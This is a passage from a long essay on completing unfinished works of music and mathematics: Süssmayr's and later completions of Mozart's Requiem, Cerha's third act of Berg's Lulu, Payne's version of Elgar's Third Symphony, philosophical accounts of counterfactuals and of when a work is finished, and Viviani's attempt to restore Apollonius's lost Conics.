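Other editors of the Requiem work as if they agree with Andrews that it is easier to say what Mozart would not have written than what he would have. They confidently correct Süssmayr's faults but disagree about what to put in their place.

One reason is that a single clear breach of an author's habits is enough to rule out a passage, but many different passages follow all of those habits. Levin added 19 bars of development to the Osanna. Suppose, for illustration, that Mozart's style allowed three acceptable ways to continue at each bar. Then $3^{19}$, or more than a billion, passages would pass any test of style, and Mozart would have written at most one of them. An editor could be right about everything Mozart would have avoided and still almost certainly choose different notes from his.

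The other reason is that completers know the tests. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that a completion matches what the author would have written, and let $q$ be the share of unfaithful completions that pass a given test. A faithful completion should nearly always pass, so a pass changes the odds on $F$ roughly as follows:

$$\frac{P(F\mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not }F\mid \text{pass})}\approx\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}\times\frac{1}{q}$$

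If half of all unfaithful completions pass the error test, a pass doubles the odds that a completion is faithful. But a modern editor who has read Maunder on parallel octaves will remove them before publishing. Then $q$, the share of unfaithful completions that pass, is close to 1, and a pass is almost no evidence of fidelity. A failure still counts heavily against the completion. The test was informative about Süssmayr because he worked in a hurry and made mistakes that a better composer would have caught.

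Excluding a possibility is easier than confirming one, but it can still be wrong because it assumes that the author would have gone on as before. The editor writing for Repertoire Explorer objected to correcting the Requiem towards Mozart's earlier practice for this reason. Berg's *Lulu* is a good example of how far evidence can confirm or exclude possibilities, because Berg left so much of it.

### Berg's *Lulu*

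In the opera *Lulu*, by the Austrian composer Alban Berg, a dancer rises through three marriages, shoots her third husband, Dr. Schön, and ends as a streetwalker in London, where Jack the Ripper kills her. Berg wanted the singers who played her three victims to return in the last scene as her three clients, with Schön's singer as Jack. He died on 24 December 1935, before he had finished orchestrating the third act.

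Berg had finished, or nearly finished, composing *Lulu* before he died. The composer and Berg scholar George Perle writes in the Metropolitan Opera's *Berg's Lulu* that Berg told his friend Anton Webern in a May 1934 letter that the composition was complete. Berg thought he needed another two or three weeks to "overhaul" it and fill a few gaps. He then orchestrated some excerpts as a concert suite and spent about three months on his Violin Concerto. He was orchestrating the rest of the opera in order when he died.

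Strawser's *Lulu Under Lock & Key* (2010), citing Perle's book on the opera, puts the short score of the third act at 1,326 bars. Berg had orchestrated 268 of these in the full score and another 122 for the suite, about 30 per cent in all. The publisher, Universal Edition, counts 416 orchestrated bars out of 1,300 in its *Lulu* and calls the music of 88 bars "somewhat uncertain". The gaps in the music itself are small. One ensemble lacks 11 bars, which Berg may have meant to use three times. In another, a wavy line and a direction that everybody should murmur stand in for 20 bars. A barrel-organ tune in the last scene has no harmony. Most of what Berg left undone was therefore orchestration, as in much of Mozart's Requiem.

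After the first two acts premiered in Zurich in 1937, Berg's widow, Helene, asked Universal Edition to publish the vocal score of the third act, the complete libretto and the full score up to the bar where her husband had stopped. By the 1950s she had changed her mind. The musicologist Hans Redlich argued for a completion in his 1957 book on Berg, and she insisted that he add a statement that Schoenberg, Webern and Alexander Zemlinsky had all looked at the third act and declined to finish it because the material was inadequate. Schubertiade Music's *An important series of Letters about the completion of Berg's final opera* describes her reply to Redlich's draft, a letter of 14 September 1954. All three men were dead by then, and she was the only source for their opinion.

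She repeated the claim in her will, which forbade anyone even to look at the manuscript, and added as another reason that Berg had told her and Webern he wanted to give the act a "basic overhauling" before he could present it to the public with a good conscience.

Her first reason is weak. According to *Helene Berg and the Management of Berg's Legacy, 1936–76*, Universal Edition had contracted with Schoenberg to complete the opera before he declined, so the publisher evidently thought someone could do it. Strawser says that Schoenberg's letters show only that he felt unable to take part. Strawser also says that Adorno thought Zemlinsky's style too remote from Berg's. Berg's biographer Willi Reich wrote in 1936 that a friend who knew Berg's music could easily finish the orchestration. All three composers may have turned the job down without thinking it impossible.

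The widow's second reason is better than her critics allowed. Berg did mention an overhaul to Webern, and he kept revising as he orchestrated. In *Klangvariation versus Texttreue*, the musicologist Hans-Ulrich Fuß finds heavy overwriting in the first 230 bars of the third act's short score, and says that Berg sometimes added new lines when he copied the music into full score. He would probably have changed the remaining 900 or so bars as well. As with Mahler's Tenth, this is a good reason not to call any completion the work its composer would have finished, but it hardly justifies stopping scholars from reading the manuscript.

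The ban also made performances less faithful. For four decades opera houses played two acts and usually closed with a short excerpt from Wedekind's play, the source of the libretto, over music from the suite. Perle argues that this misrepresented the first two acts too, because the audience never saw the husbands return as clients.

### Cerha's version and its rivals

In June 1962 the Viennese composer Friedrich Cerha saw the two-act version and found it painful. According to Allen's *Friedrich Cerha, 96, who finished another composer's masterpiece, dies*, Cerha went to Universal Edition the next day, asked for whatever documents it had, and set to work in secret. The publisher publicly supported the widow's ban. Cerha finished in 1974 and revised the score after she died in August 1976.

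Parterre Box's *Special baby* (2024), which reprints a 1977 review, describes opera companies from Paris to Santa Fe claiming the first performance and says court battles were expected. The Alban Berg Foundation, set up by Helene Berg, went to court to stop the third act from being performed. The Metropolitan Opera's *Lulu after Berg's Death* records that the Foundation failed, but doesn't give either side's arguments. The will was the obvious basis for the Foundation's case. The case was about whether the performance could go ahead, so its result is not evidence that Cerha chose the instruments Berg would have chosen.

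The Paris Opera staged the three-act *Lulu* on 24 February 1979, with Pierre Boulez conducting. Time's *After 43 years a modern masterpiece is finally complete* called Cerha's work seamless, and Perle wrote that one never has the impression of another hand at work in the orchestration. Cerha later corrected many small details and remarked in *Some Further Notes on My Realization of Act III of Lulu* that only the performers noticed. This reflects how minor the changes were, but it also suggests that an audience's failure to hear a join is weak evidence that there isn't one.

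Fuß has since made the most careful case against Cerha's orchestration. Much of the third act reuses earlier music, including 227 of the 590 bars in the last scene. Cerha generally gave such passages the instruments Berg had used the first time. This seems the safest method, since it follows Berg's own scoring.

Fuß tested it on the parts of the opera that Berg did orchestrate, and found that Berg usually changed the instruments when music returned, especially after the turning point in the middle of the opera. When Countess Geschwitz admires Lulu's portrait, her chords are scored for rich strings with piano arpeggios and a triangle. When the chords return, Lulu is ill and her portrait faces the wall. Berg mutes the strings and horns, gives some notes to a saxophone, and drops the arpeggios and the triangle. Violins in octaves close Lulu's great song in the second act, and two strained clarinets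 replace them in the third. In Cerha's London scene, however, the elegant salon music from the first act returns almost unchanged while Lulu sells herself in an attic. Cerha's scoring resembles Berg's in single passages but departs from Berg's practice across the opera as a whole.

Some evidence supports Cerha. Berg kept the original scoring of a long first-act interlude when he brought it back in the part of the finale he orchestrated for the suite. In 1964 Perle took this as proof that the other returning passages should keep their scoring too. Berg wrote "from here exactly as in Act II (but strings with mutes)" over one passage in the short score, which confirms that he both reused earlier scoring and altered it. Perle also thought Berg had left out instrumental indications where the earlier scoring already determined the instruments. Fuß replies that Berg normally added such indications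 only when he orchestrated. Even the ones he wrote are unreliable, since in one passage he planned a flute to accompany the singer and then used a saxophone. Fuß grants that Cerha knew exact repetition was the exception in Berg and had little choice of method while people were still fighting over whether to complete the opera.

On balance Fuß has the better of the argument, but his evidence mostly excludes. It gives good grounds for thinking that Berg would not have repeated whole sections unchanged, and very little for saying which instruments he would have chosen instead. Copyright in *Lulu* ran out in 2005, and musicians who wanted something other than Cerha's solution went in different directions:

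- Eberhard Kloke's version, first staged in Copenhagen in 2010, has piano and accordion play parts of the short score, so that listeners can hear where Berg's orchestration stops. It also offers companies optional cuts.
- David Robert Coleman, in Berlin in 2012, gave the barrel-organ tune to steel drums, glockenspiel, xylophone and clarinets, to suggest a jukebox.
- Johannes Harneit, in Hamburg in 2017, scored the London scene for a small band behind the stage, starting from Berg's own barrel-organ sound.

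Fuß thinks the Hamburg version is in some respects more faithful to Berg's fragment than Cerha's, because the quotations from the first act finally sound worn out. But its thin sound doesn't fit the ending, which Berg himself had scored for full orchestra, and the Hamburg team added his Violin Concerto as an epilogue to compensate. Perle, who admired Cerha's score, had already conceded that we can never know how much Berg's orchestration would have differed from it.

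### Elgar's Third Symphony

Edward Elgar died in 1934, leaving about 140 pages of sketches for a symphony that the BBC had commissioned. On his deathbed, with his daughter present, he spoke about them to his friend W. H. Reed, a violinist. In Reed's account, Elgar said that it was all bits and pieces and no one would understand, then added, "Don't let anyone tinker with it... I think you had better burn it." Reed took the remark about burning as a suggestion, but promised that no one would ever tinker with the music. In 1936 he printed facsimiles of more than a third of the sketches in a memoir.

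But Elgar had also said, according to MusicWeb International, that if he couldn't complete the symphony, somebody would, or would write a better one, "in 50 or 500 years". An editor who follows the principle of final intention would prefer the later statement, presumably the deathbed words. That principle assumes that an author's last thoughts are the most considered, which is doubtful for a man in despair.

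The English composer Anthony Payne came across the sketches in the early 1970s and worked on them intermittently for more than twenty years. The Elgar Society's *Symphony No 3* (2014) separates two questions he faced: whether anyone could reconstruct the symphony essentially as Elgar had envisaged it, and whether it was right to try. In the mid-1990s the BBC asked him for a programme about his work. The trustees agreed to let the programme include the sketches, provided nobody extended them.

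In 1997, alongside Pappenheim's article, Payne set out his reasons for going further. He thought despair and being out of fashion had upset Elgar's judgement, and that Elgar feared a bad completion would damage his reputation further. Elgar's unfinished opera seemed less workable, yet he placed no ban on it. Eric Fenby had helped the ailing Delius write down his last works and had offered to do the same for Elgar. He wondered whether Elgar was thinking of him when he made the ban. Payne also argued that an artist of Elgar's stature "belongs to us all".

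These reasons vary in strength. The change in Elgar's reputation matters if he was protecting it, but that is Payne's guess. The contrast with the opera could equally mean that he cared more about the symphony. Elgar turned Fenby down, which suggests that he didn't want a collaborator even while he was alive to direct one. The claim that great artists belong to everyone has nothing to do with what Elgar wanted. Payne's remark that Elgar "should have burnt it himself" is the same argument about leaving drafts behind that Didion rejected in Hemingway's case.

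The sketches are uneven evidence on the other question. Elgar had finished the first movement's exposition, the section that presents its themes, in short score, and had written out much of the exposition's later return. Payne thought the second movement needed only "a few discreet guesses", because its main theme came from Elgar's earlier music for a play, *King Arthur*. Elgar had sketched roughly the first half of the slow movement and nearly all the exposition of the finale. Nothing survived for the development and coda of the first movement or for the later parts of the last two. In March 1997 Payne called these "crucial gaps that will always prevent a convincing completion" of the kind Cooke had achieved with Mahler.

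Payne filled the gaps even though Elgar had left no hint of how the symphony should end. According to notes published by eClassical, during a sleepless night Payne thought of "The Wagon Passes", a short orchestral piece by Elgar in which a repeated figure grows louder and then fades away. He treated the finale's main motif in the same way, and wrote that he trusted his intuition. The ending passes the test of likeness because its method comes from late Elgar, but there is no documentary evidence that Elgar thought of using it here.

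Elgar's family had opposed a completion of the Third Symphony and then changed its mind. Kennedy (2014), in *Elgar Payne Symphony No 3*, calls the approaching end of copyright in 2004 "the deciding factor", since after that anybody could tinker with the work. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that eight surviving relatives had asked Payne for the completion, and quoted Elgar's grandnephew Paul Grafton: "I hope the old chap will rest easy and forgive us." The copyright deadline had forced the relatives to choose, and they sensibly chose a careful completer over an unknown one.

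The score reached the public in 1998 as Elgar's sketches "elaborated by Anthony Payne". That description is fair, though most people probably call it Elgar's Third. A writer in the Elgar Society's journal (2002) admitted asking, while getting to know the piece, "who then is the composer here?"

### Evidence or ruling

Newly available documents have settled some disputes on the evidence, as the Requiem manuscripts did, but only over what the author had written down.

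Heirs settled more cases than documents did, by deciding who could perform or publish what. Alma Mahler forbade Cooke's score and later allowed it, while Helene Berg asked for the third act of *Lulu* to be published in 1937 and later banned anyone from reading it. The manuscript of the act was the same both times, so at most one of Helene Berg's decisions could have reflected its quality. An heir may know something useful, such as Alban Berg's wish to overhaul the act, but that should count as testimony for others to compare with the documents. Fuß's study of the short score allows that comparison in this case.

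The end of copyright is a purely legal event, but it can improve the evidence by letting rival completers try. The improvement is only partial because a completer's own contribution has a separate copyright. Coleman wrote his version because the Berlin production left out the Paris scene and, for copyright reasons, could not use Cerha's score with that cut.

Adoption by performers is harder to classify. Conductors' choice of a version carries some weight because they know the composer's music well, but they also need a score that is playable, legal and available for hire. Pappenheim notes that Toscanini refused to conduct Franco Alfano's ending to Puccini's *Turandot* at the premiere in 1926, and that the public now happily accepts it. That change of attitude did not depend on learning more about Puccini's intentions.

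In other cases, no single version has prevailed. Universal Edition now offers the two-act *Lulu* and the three-act completions by Cerha and Kloke, and readers can likewise buy two versions of Ellison's second novel. A company may choose a version of *Lulu* for its running time, so the differences don't reliably show how much Berg left open. But when the versions are clearly marked, listeners can at least find out whose decisions they are hearing. In November 2025 the Arnold Schönberg Center's *Volume presentation "Lulu"* (2025) announced the opera's first historical-critical edition, which prints only what Berg left.

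## Is there a fact about how the author would have finished?

Fuß could show that Berg would not have repeated whole sections of *Lulu* with unchanged instruments, but he could not say which instruments Berg would have chosen. Perhaps there is an answer but too little evidence to find it, in which case one of the rival third acts may be right without anyone knowing it. Or perhaps there is no answer, because Berg died before he chose and nothing else settles the matter, in which case none of them can be right. Philosophers have worked on this kind of question for decades, mostly using examples about matches and coins.

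### A conditional about something that never happened

Maunder's claim that Mozart meant the Amen fugue to end the Sequence is about Mozart's plans in 1791. A completer who wants fidelity to what Mozart would have written also needs it to be true that Mozart would have kept to the plan. That is, if Mozart had lived to finish the Requiem, he would have ended the Sequence with the fugue. Philosophers call such a conditional a counterfactual, because its first half usually describes something that did not happen. They write it as $A > C$, where $A$ is "Mozart lived to finish the Requiem" and $C$ is "he ended the Sequence with the fugue".

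Anyone who considers a counterfactual has to change some facts and keep others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces the modern debate to Nelson Goodman, who pointed out in 1947 how hard it is to say which facts to keep. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match was dry and the room had oxygen. It cannot assume every actual fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman found no way to sort the facts without relying on other counterfactuals.

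The answer can reverse depending on which facts are held fixed. In an example by W. V. Quine, one person says that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War he would have used the atom bomb, and another says he would have used catapults. The first keeps Caesar's ruthlessness but updates his weapons, while the second keeps the weapons. Finnissy's and Ostrzyga's completions of Mozart's Requiem differ in much the same way. Finnissy imagined a Mozart who knew later composers, and Ostrzyga kept him in 1791, so their completions do not really compete. Most editors, like Ostrzyga, keep the commission, the sketches and Mozart's recent study of Bach, and change only his death.

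### The nearest situations in which Mozart lived

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals around 1970. Philosophers accept it "to an unusual extent", as Alan Hájek remarks in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, a paper that attacks it. On this account, the counterfactual $A > C$ is true if $C$ holds in the nearest possible situations in which $A$ holds, where "nearest" means most like what actually happened.

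Mozart left the Lacrimosa unfinished after eight bars. Its text ends with the word "Amen", and in all the situations most like ours in which he recovered and finished it, he presumably set the text he had in front of him. So he would have set an "Amen". We can say he would have set it *as the sketched fugue* only if the fugue appears in all of those situations too.

The answer depends on what makes a situation near, and overall resemblance is the wrong standard. By that standard, the nearest situation in which Mozart finished the Requiem would be one where he happened to write exactly what Süssmayr wrote, since the next two centuries of concerts could then go almost as they did. This implies that Mozart would have written Süssmayr's parallel fifths, which is absurd. Kit Fine raised this sort of objection in 1975 with an example about Richard Nixon and a nuclear button. If Nixon had pressed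 it, there would have been a war, even though a world where the button failed would look much more like ours.

Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking the kinds of resemblance. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by keeping history exactly the same over as large a region as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Rough resemblance after history diverges counts for little or nothing. For the Requiem, this means keeping history as it was until late 1791, letting Mozart's illness ease through some tiny change, and letting events continue from there. Sounding like the version audiences know gives a completion no advantage on this ranking.

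Philosophers still dispute the ranking, and Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* raises an objection that applies to editors. If nearness meant changing as little as possible, then if someone of ordinary height had been at least seven feet tall, they would have been *exactly* seven feet tall. By the same logic, if Mozart had written a longer Osanna than Süssmayr's, he would have made it one bar longer, which is implausible. Editors may have good reasons to add as little as they can, but a small change to Süssmayr's score is not a better guess at what Mozart would have written just because it is small.

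### Stalnaker and Lewis on open cases

Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single nearest situation. In that situation Mozart either uses the fugue or does not, so the following always holds:

$$(A > C)\ \text{ or }\ (A > \text{not-}C)$$

Lewis allowed several situations to be equally near to the actual one. If Mozart keeps the fugue in some of the nearest situations and drops it in others, "he would have used it" and "he would not have used it" are both false, though it is true that he might have used it and might not have.

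Stalnaker's assumption seems to commit him to a hidden fact about Mozart's choice. He avoided this by accepting that nothing may determine which of several situations is nearest, in which case it is indeterminate which of the two claims is true. He explained this with two stories, which Hájek quotes. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and a thief runs off with it before they see how it landed. One says heads, the other says tails, and one of them must be right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Here Stalnaker sees "little inclination to say that one of them must be right", unless somebody can point to a fact that makes one of the claims true.

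Scholars who argue about the opening of the Sanctus in Mozart's Requiem may be trying to recover a decision he made, if he left a sketch that is now lost. If he left no sketch, they are arguing about a decision he never made.

Stalnaker's view fits the way people talk about likelihood. Most people think it 50 per cent likely that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it. On Lewis's view, "it would have landed heads" is false when situations where it lands heads and situations where it lands tails are equally near, and a claim known to be false cannot be 50 per cent likely. An editor who thinks that Mozart *probably* would have used the fugue faces the same problem. Lewis's defenders can reply that the likelihood belongs inside the conditional: if Mozart had lived, there would have been a good chance of his using the fugue. That can be true in every near situation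 even though the situations differ about the fugue. This is a good reply, and a claim of this kind may be the most that Callahan could have made when he arranged Ellison's scenes in their "most probable" order.

### Hájek's argument that such claims are mostly false

Hájek goes further than Lewis. He thinks that most of the counterfactuals people utter are false, including "if I were to jump, I would come down". His argument has three steps, here applied to the fugue:

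1. If Mozart had lived, there would have been some chance of his not using the fugue.
2. So if he had lived, he might not have used it.
3. "He might not have used it" contradicts "he would have used it", so the second claim is false.

Hájek bases the first step of his argument about jumping on quantum mechanics, which gives a jumper a minute chance of not landing. For completions, the same step can rest on evidence that composers revised their drafts. Mozart changed his sketch for the Rex tremendae when he wrote out the movement, and Mahler reworked the structure of the Ninth after drafting it, so the chance that either would have changed something else was much larger than the jumper's chance of not landing.

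A very high chance does not make the claim true either. Suppose an editor composes 100 bars and has a 95 per cent chance of matching Mozart in each, and treat the bars as independent. If a high chance were enough for "would", Mozart would have written each of the editor's bars, and therefore the whole passage. But the chance of a match in all 100 bars is $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6 per cent, so by the same rule Mozart would not have written the passage. The rule therefore leads to a contradiction. Hájek makes the same point with 100 million tosses of a heavily biased coin.

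Philosophers have attacked each step. A determinist can deny the first by arguing that Mozart's character and circumstances fixed what he would do. Hájek replies that "if Mozart had lived" is still too vague, because it covers many different recoveries. He holds that a counterfactual is false if it fails for even one way of making its first half true, so "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" fails because of Baghdad. *Unspecific antecedents* gives an example that makes the principle attractive. If Bob's medication would have caused a severe reaction had he drunk wine, it would presumably have caused one had he drunk red wine. But other examples count against the principle. Many people accept that Spain, had it entered the Second World War on either side, would have joined the Axis, yet nobody infers that it would have done so even if it had joined the Allies. So we may be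 entitled to ignore a remote possibility, such as a Mozart who recovered and gave up music, but we can't ignore a recovery that took a month longer, which alone might have changed how he ended the Sequence.

Karen Lewis offers a different reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that bizarre possibilities are irrelevant in everyday conversation, so "I would come down" is true there. Hájek objects that people take back what they said when they hear about the bizarre possibilities. By contrast, someone who says at a party that all the beer is in the fridge doesn't take it back when the talk turns to all the beer in the world, because everyone knew which beer she meant. Whoever is right about jumping, Lewis's reply doesn't help a completer, because editors can't dismiss a different ending as a bizarre possibility when it is what they are arguing about.

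The third step is the easiest to resist. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that some counterfactuals are true because of basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else in the world explains. "He might not have used the fugue" would then show that we cannot *know* he would have used it, but it could still be true that he would have. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism* and traces the idea back to the Molinists, theologians who held that God knows what people would freely have done in circumstances that never arose. If Stefánsson and the Molinists are right, one completion could be the right one, but an editor would have no evidence to identify it.

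If Mozart keeps the fugue in some of the nearest situations and drops it in others, the views give these results:

| Claim | Stalnaker | Lewis | Hájek |
|---|---|---|---|
| He would have used the sketched fugue | Indeterminate | False | False |
| He would not have used it | Indeterminate | False | False |
| He would have set the word "Amen" | True | True | False as it stands, but true with "very probably" |

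An editor can accept any of the three. The first claim is not true under any of them, and no archival evidence could show whether it is better called "false" or "indeterminate".

### When is a work finished?

The argument so far has assumed that we know what it is to finish a work. In *The Complete Work* (2014), Kelly Trogdon and Paisley Livingston compare two heaps of old stones that look exactly alike. One is a medieval chapel whose builders had to stop halfway, and the other is an artificial ruin from the eighteenth century. Only the artificial ruin is finished, so looking at a work isn't enough to tell whether it is finished. Livingston had earlier distinguished *genetic* completeness, which depends on how the work came about, from *aesthetic* completeness, which depends on qualities such as unity. The two movements of Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony may well be aesthetically complete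 without being genetically complete.

Livingston at first thought that a work is finished when the artist decides, on reflection and without serious coercion, that it is. But Géricault decided that *The Raft of the Medusa* was done, had it carried to the exhibition building, looked at it again and changed the composition. Livingston and Archer (2010), in *Artistic collaboration and the completion of works of art*, therefore required the decision to be effective, meaning that the artist does not later overturn it. Trogdon and Livingston instead held that a work is finished once its artist is disposed, for artistic reasons, to leave it alone even when someone points out a possible improvement, so an artist who gives up in despair has not finished the work.

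On any of these views, Mozart's Requiem and Mahler's Tenth are unfinished, and nobody else can finish them. Trogdon and Livingston say this explicitly about Elgar's Third Symphony. Elgar never saw himself as sharing a project with Payne, so in their view the two were not collaborators. Payne finished a new work of which he is the sole author, using Elgar as his source. This seems harsh, since the first movement is largely Elgar's, but it clarifies that a listener is judging how closely Payne's symphony follows its source, not whether Elgar's symphony now exists.

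Darren Hudson Hick proposed a simpler test, under which a work is finished if it has reached the public and the artist has not said that it is incomplete. Taken literally, this would make *The Garden of Eden* a finished novel, since Scribner's published it after Hemingway's death. The obvious fix is to require that the artist release the work, but this makes the test depend on the artist's decision again. Livingston, who answered Hick in *When a work is finished* (2008), also makes that decision essential.

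Mahler died before he could hear his Ninth and give the scoring his usual last revision. If he was still disposed to revise it, the disposition view has the awkward result that the Ninth was unfinished too, unless rescoring is as trivial as the corrected misprints that Trogdon and Livingston set aside. *How to Understand the Completion of Art* (Grafton-Cardwell 2020) suggests a way to avoid this by taking seriously the idea that a work may be complete in one way and not in another. The Ninth could then be complete in structure but not in orchestration, and Süssmayr's Requiem could be complete as a mass for a church to sing but not as a work by Mozart.

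### Could an informed audience supply the intention?

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson argues that a literary work means what a suitably informed audience's best hypothesis would say the author intended, whether or not the author privately intended it. The audience bases this hypothesis on the text, the author's other public work and the circumstances of writing. Someone completing a work by Mozart might adapt this theory and call a passage faithful if people who know his music well would attribute it to him.

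People could at least apply that standard, but Levinson's audience interprets words that an author chose and released, and for most of the Osanna there may be none. If the audience does not know who chose the words, its best hypothesis can also be about the wrong person. Readers in 1986 who thought that Hemingway had written about a single troubled marriage were partly interpreting Jenks's cuts. Levinson also lets artistic merit help decide between hypotheses that the evidence supports equally. Critics may find that reasonable in interpretation, but it would let a completion count as more faithful because it is better music, even though Mozart might have written something duller.

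Trogdon (2024), in *Complete Artworks without Authors*, gives a more general reason not to treat finishing like meaning. He considers whether a work with no author could be finished, using the 1967 film *Casino Royale*, whose seven directors were told not to communicate with one another. On Robert Stecker's account, a work's meaning comes partly from what the author successfully intended, and convention and context can supply a meaning without an author. Trogdon rejects a similar account of completion because, if convention and context could finish a work by themselves, they would finish every work, and an author's decision to stop would make no difference. Meaning avoids this problem because the author still affects *which* meaning a work has, whereas a work is either finished or not. So two centuries of use may affect what Süssmayr's Requiem means to its listeners, but that use cannot take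 the place of Mozart finishing it.

### What can be true of a completion

On the nearest-situations account, a completer can claim that Mozart *might*, *would* or *would not* have written a passage. He might have written it if it appears in at least one of the nearest situations in which he lived, would have if it appears in all of them, and would not have if it appears in none. An Osanna that stays in D major and one that stays in B flat could both be things he might have written, and both could be consistent with everything he did, but at most one could be what he would have written. Ostrzyga's aim, to write what Mozart "could have written in 1791", is a claim about what he might have written.

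We can firmly rule out some completions because, although what Mozart wrote may vary across the near situations, there are things he wrote in none of them. For example, he never wrote for the saxophone, which was invented about fifty years after his death. Hájek would insist on adding "very probably", but he accepts claims of that form. He gives the example that if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, very probably nobody else would have.

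By the same reasoning, any long passage an editor composes is very probably not what Mozart would have written, however good it is. We learn something by ruling out passages only when we rule out a whole class of them, such as all those in which a bass seventh rises when it should fall.

Positive claims can be firm too if they are general enough. Berg would have brought Schön's singer back as Jack the Ripper, because he had planned the opera around that doubling, and he would have rescored some of the returning music. An emulated researcher's answer can be sound at the same level of generality. It may be clear that the researcher would have rejected a certain assumption, although no particular proof is the one she would have written.

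We can rule out a saxophone more confidently than a rising seventh. Ruling out the saxophone depends on when it was invented, which Mozart could not have affected, while ruling out the rising seventh assumes that he would have kept his habits.

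## What happened when the missing part turned up?

Very rarely, a lost passage has turned up after someone else tried to supply it, and scholars could then check whether the attempt was right. Two good examples are a Greek treatise on geometry and a piano rondo by Mozart. In a third case, a rondo for horn, the missing pages turned up although nobody had noticed they were gone.

All three concern lost texts, so we cannot use them to judge how well Cooke or Payne guessed at decisions that Mahler and Elgar never made. The Amen sketch for the Requiem doesn't help either, because Mozart may have dropped the idea.

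### The missing books of Apollonius

Apollonius of Perga (about 262 to 180 BC) wrote the *Conics*, eight books on the ellipse, parabola and hyperbola, the curves a plane makes when it slices a cone. Western Europe had only the first four, which survived in Greek. Readers knew roughly what the other four contained because Apollonius had summarised the whole work in a prefatory letter to Eudemus, and Pappus, a later Greek writer, had described it. The fifth book dealt with "maxima and minima" and the sixth with equal and similar conics.

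The Sicilian mathematician Francesco Maurolico tried to supply both books from these hints. Ciocci (2026), in *Rediscovering Apollonius in the Renaissance*, quotes a letter from the 1550s in which Maurolico says he had not seen the remaining books and had composed "certain theorems" himself, going by what Apollonius told Eudemus. The restoration seems to rework material from a treatise on conics, now lost, that he probably wrote in 1534, when he could read only excerpts of Apollonius. That treatise already covered similarity. Ciocci describes him as a mathematician first. Where the inherited text of the earlier books had a gap, he wrote a proof that satisfied him and did not try to work out Apollonius's own. His Books V and VI are therefore best understood as his own geometry on subjects that Apollonius had named.

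Maurolico died in 1575, and the missing books reached Rome in an Arabic manuscript three years later, so he cannot have copied them. The only weakness in this argument is that his restoration survives solely in an edition printed at Messina in 1654. By then the French scholar Marin Mersenne had published extracts from a second Arabic copy in Leiden, including the first proposition of Book VI. An editor could have revised Maurolico's text to match, though nothing suggests that anyone did.

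Mersenne's extracts misled Claude Mydorge, a good judge who was writing his own treatise on conics, into doubting that the last three books were by Apollonius. Del Centina and Fiocca explain in *Borelli's Edition of Books V-VII of Apollonius's Conics* that he objected to the first proposition of Book VI because it covered only right cones, whose axis is perpendicular to the base, although it also holds for slanted cones. Apollonius had treated cones of every kind in the earlier books. Judging the text by its likeness to those books was reasonable, but it led Mydorge to reject a genuine work.

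Historians still discuss why Apollonius narrowed his subject. Brigaglia (2012), in *Apollonius de Pergé, Coniques. Tome 4*, reviews Roshdi Rashed's edition of the Arabic text and reports Rashed's suggestion that the reason lies in the book's closing problems. These problems are to find a cone that contains a given curve, and they have a single solution only if the cone must be a right cone. If Rashed is right, Apollonius had a good reason that nobody could have guessed from the first four books. The editor who refused to correct the Requiem towards Mozart's usual practice was worried about this sort of mistake, in which a reconstruction follows an author's habits where the author had reason to depart from them.

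### Viviani's sealed draft

The Arabic manuscript stayed unpublished for eighty years, first in Rome and then in Florence, while its owners, the Medici family, turned down several requests to translate it. Giovanni Alfonso Borelli, professor of mathematics at Pisa, got permission in 1658. Tripepi (2023), in *International Perspectives on the Florentine Edition of Apollonius' Conics*, notes that he had earlier helped with the Messina edition of Maurolico. Borelli took the manuscript to Rome and translated it with Abraham Ecchellensis, a Lebanese scholar of Arabic.

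Vincenzo Viviani, a former pupil of Galileo, had been working on his own version of Book V since he was 22, but family troubles and poor health had delayed it. When he heard about the translation in June 1658, he hurried to publish before it made his labour pointless. He also had to show that he had not copied, and the people around him took some trouble to help:

- On 8 July 1658 the Grand Duke of Tuscany put his seal on the manuscript. This must have been Viviani's draft, since the Arabic volume was in Rome.
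- On 20 July Borelli wrote to Viviani approving the plan and offering to testify "that you did not know anything from these last books".
- Viviani obtained a certificate that he understood no Arabic and knew nothing of the manuscript. According to Hutton (1796), in *Viviani (Vincentio)*, he would not even let Borelli send him an account of it.
- The translators kept the contents secret until Viviani's book came out in 1659, as Natucci relates in *Viviani, Vincenzo*. Their own edition followed in August 1661.

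The seal was the most useful evidence, because it established what Viviani had written by a certain date. The translators had begun with the four books that everyone already knew, and Borelli did not report that he was nearly finished until the middle of August. On 8 July, probably no one could have told Viviani much about Book V. Borelli was a good witness because he and Viviani were on poor terms, which the wait for Viviani's book made worse. A later mathematician, Guido Grandi, claimed that Borelli praised Viviani only reluctantly in the 1661 preface.

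These precautions still had gaps. The seal covered only the pages under it, and Viviani resumed work on the book before he printed it, so we have only his word for anything he added after 8 July. His ignorance of Arabic is also weaker evidence of his independence than it appears. Tripepi points out that Borelli could not read Arabic either, yet he recognised the first four books from their diagrams. The manuscript had been in Florence since the early seventeenth century, and Viviani had served the Medici court there from his youth. A geometer could have learned a good deal by leafing through it. There is no sign that Viviani did, but the seal would not have revealed it.

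The arrangement in Florence amounted to a held-out test of how well a restorer can recover a lost text, though the final comparison was done badly. Nobody there intended it as a test, and Viviani wanted to protect his credit.

### How close Viviani came

Natucci writes that the 1661 edition made it possible to "ascertain the substantial similarity between the two works", but lists no theorem that they share. In the eighteenth century, Hutton wrote that Viviani "had more than divined" and seemed superior to Apollonius. This praises Viviani's mathematics but would count against the fidelity of his reconstruction, because any theorems he proved beyond those of Apollonius were not in the lost book.

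We can still work out how much a similarity of this kind ought to impress us. Book V asks about the shortest and longest lines from a given point to a conic. The simplest question of this kind concerns a parabola $y^2 = cx$, where $c$ is a fixed length, and a point on its axis at distance $a$ from the tip. The squared distance from this point to the curve is

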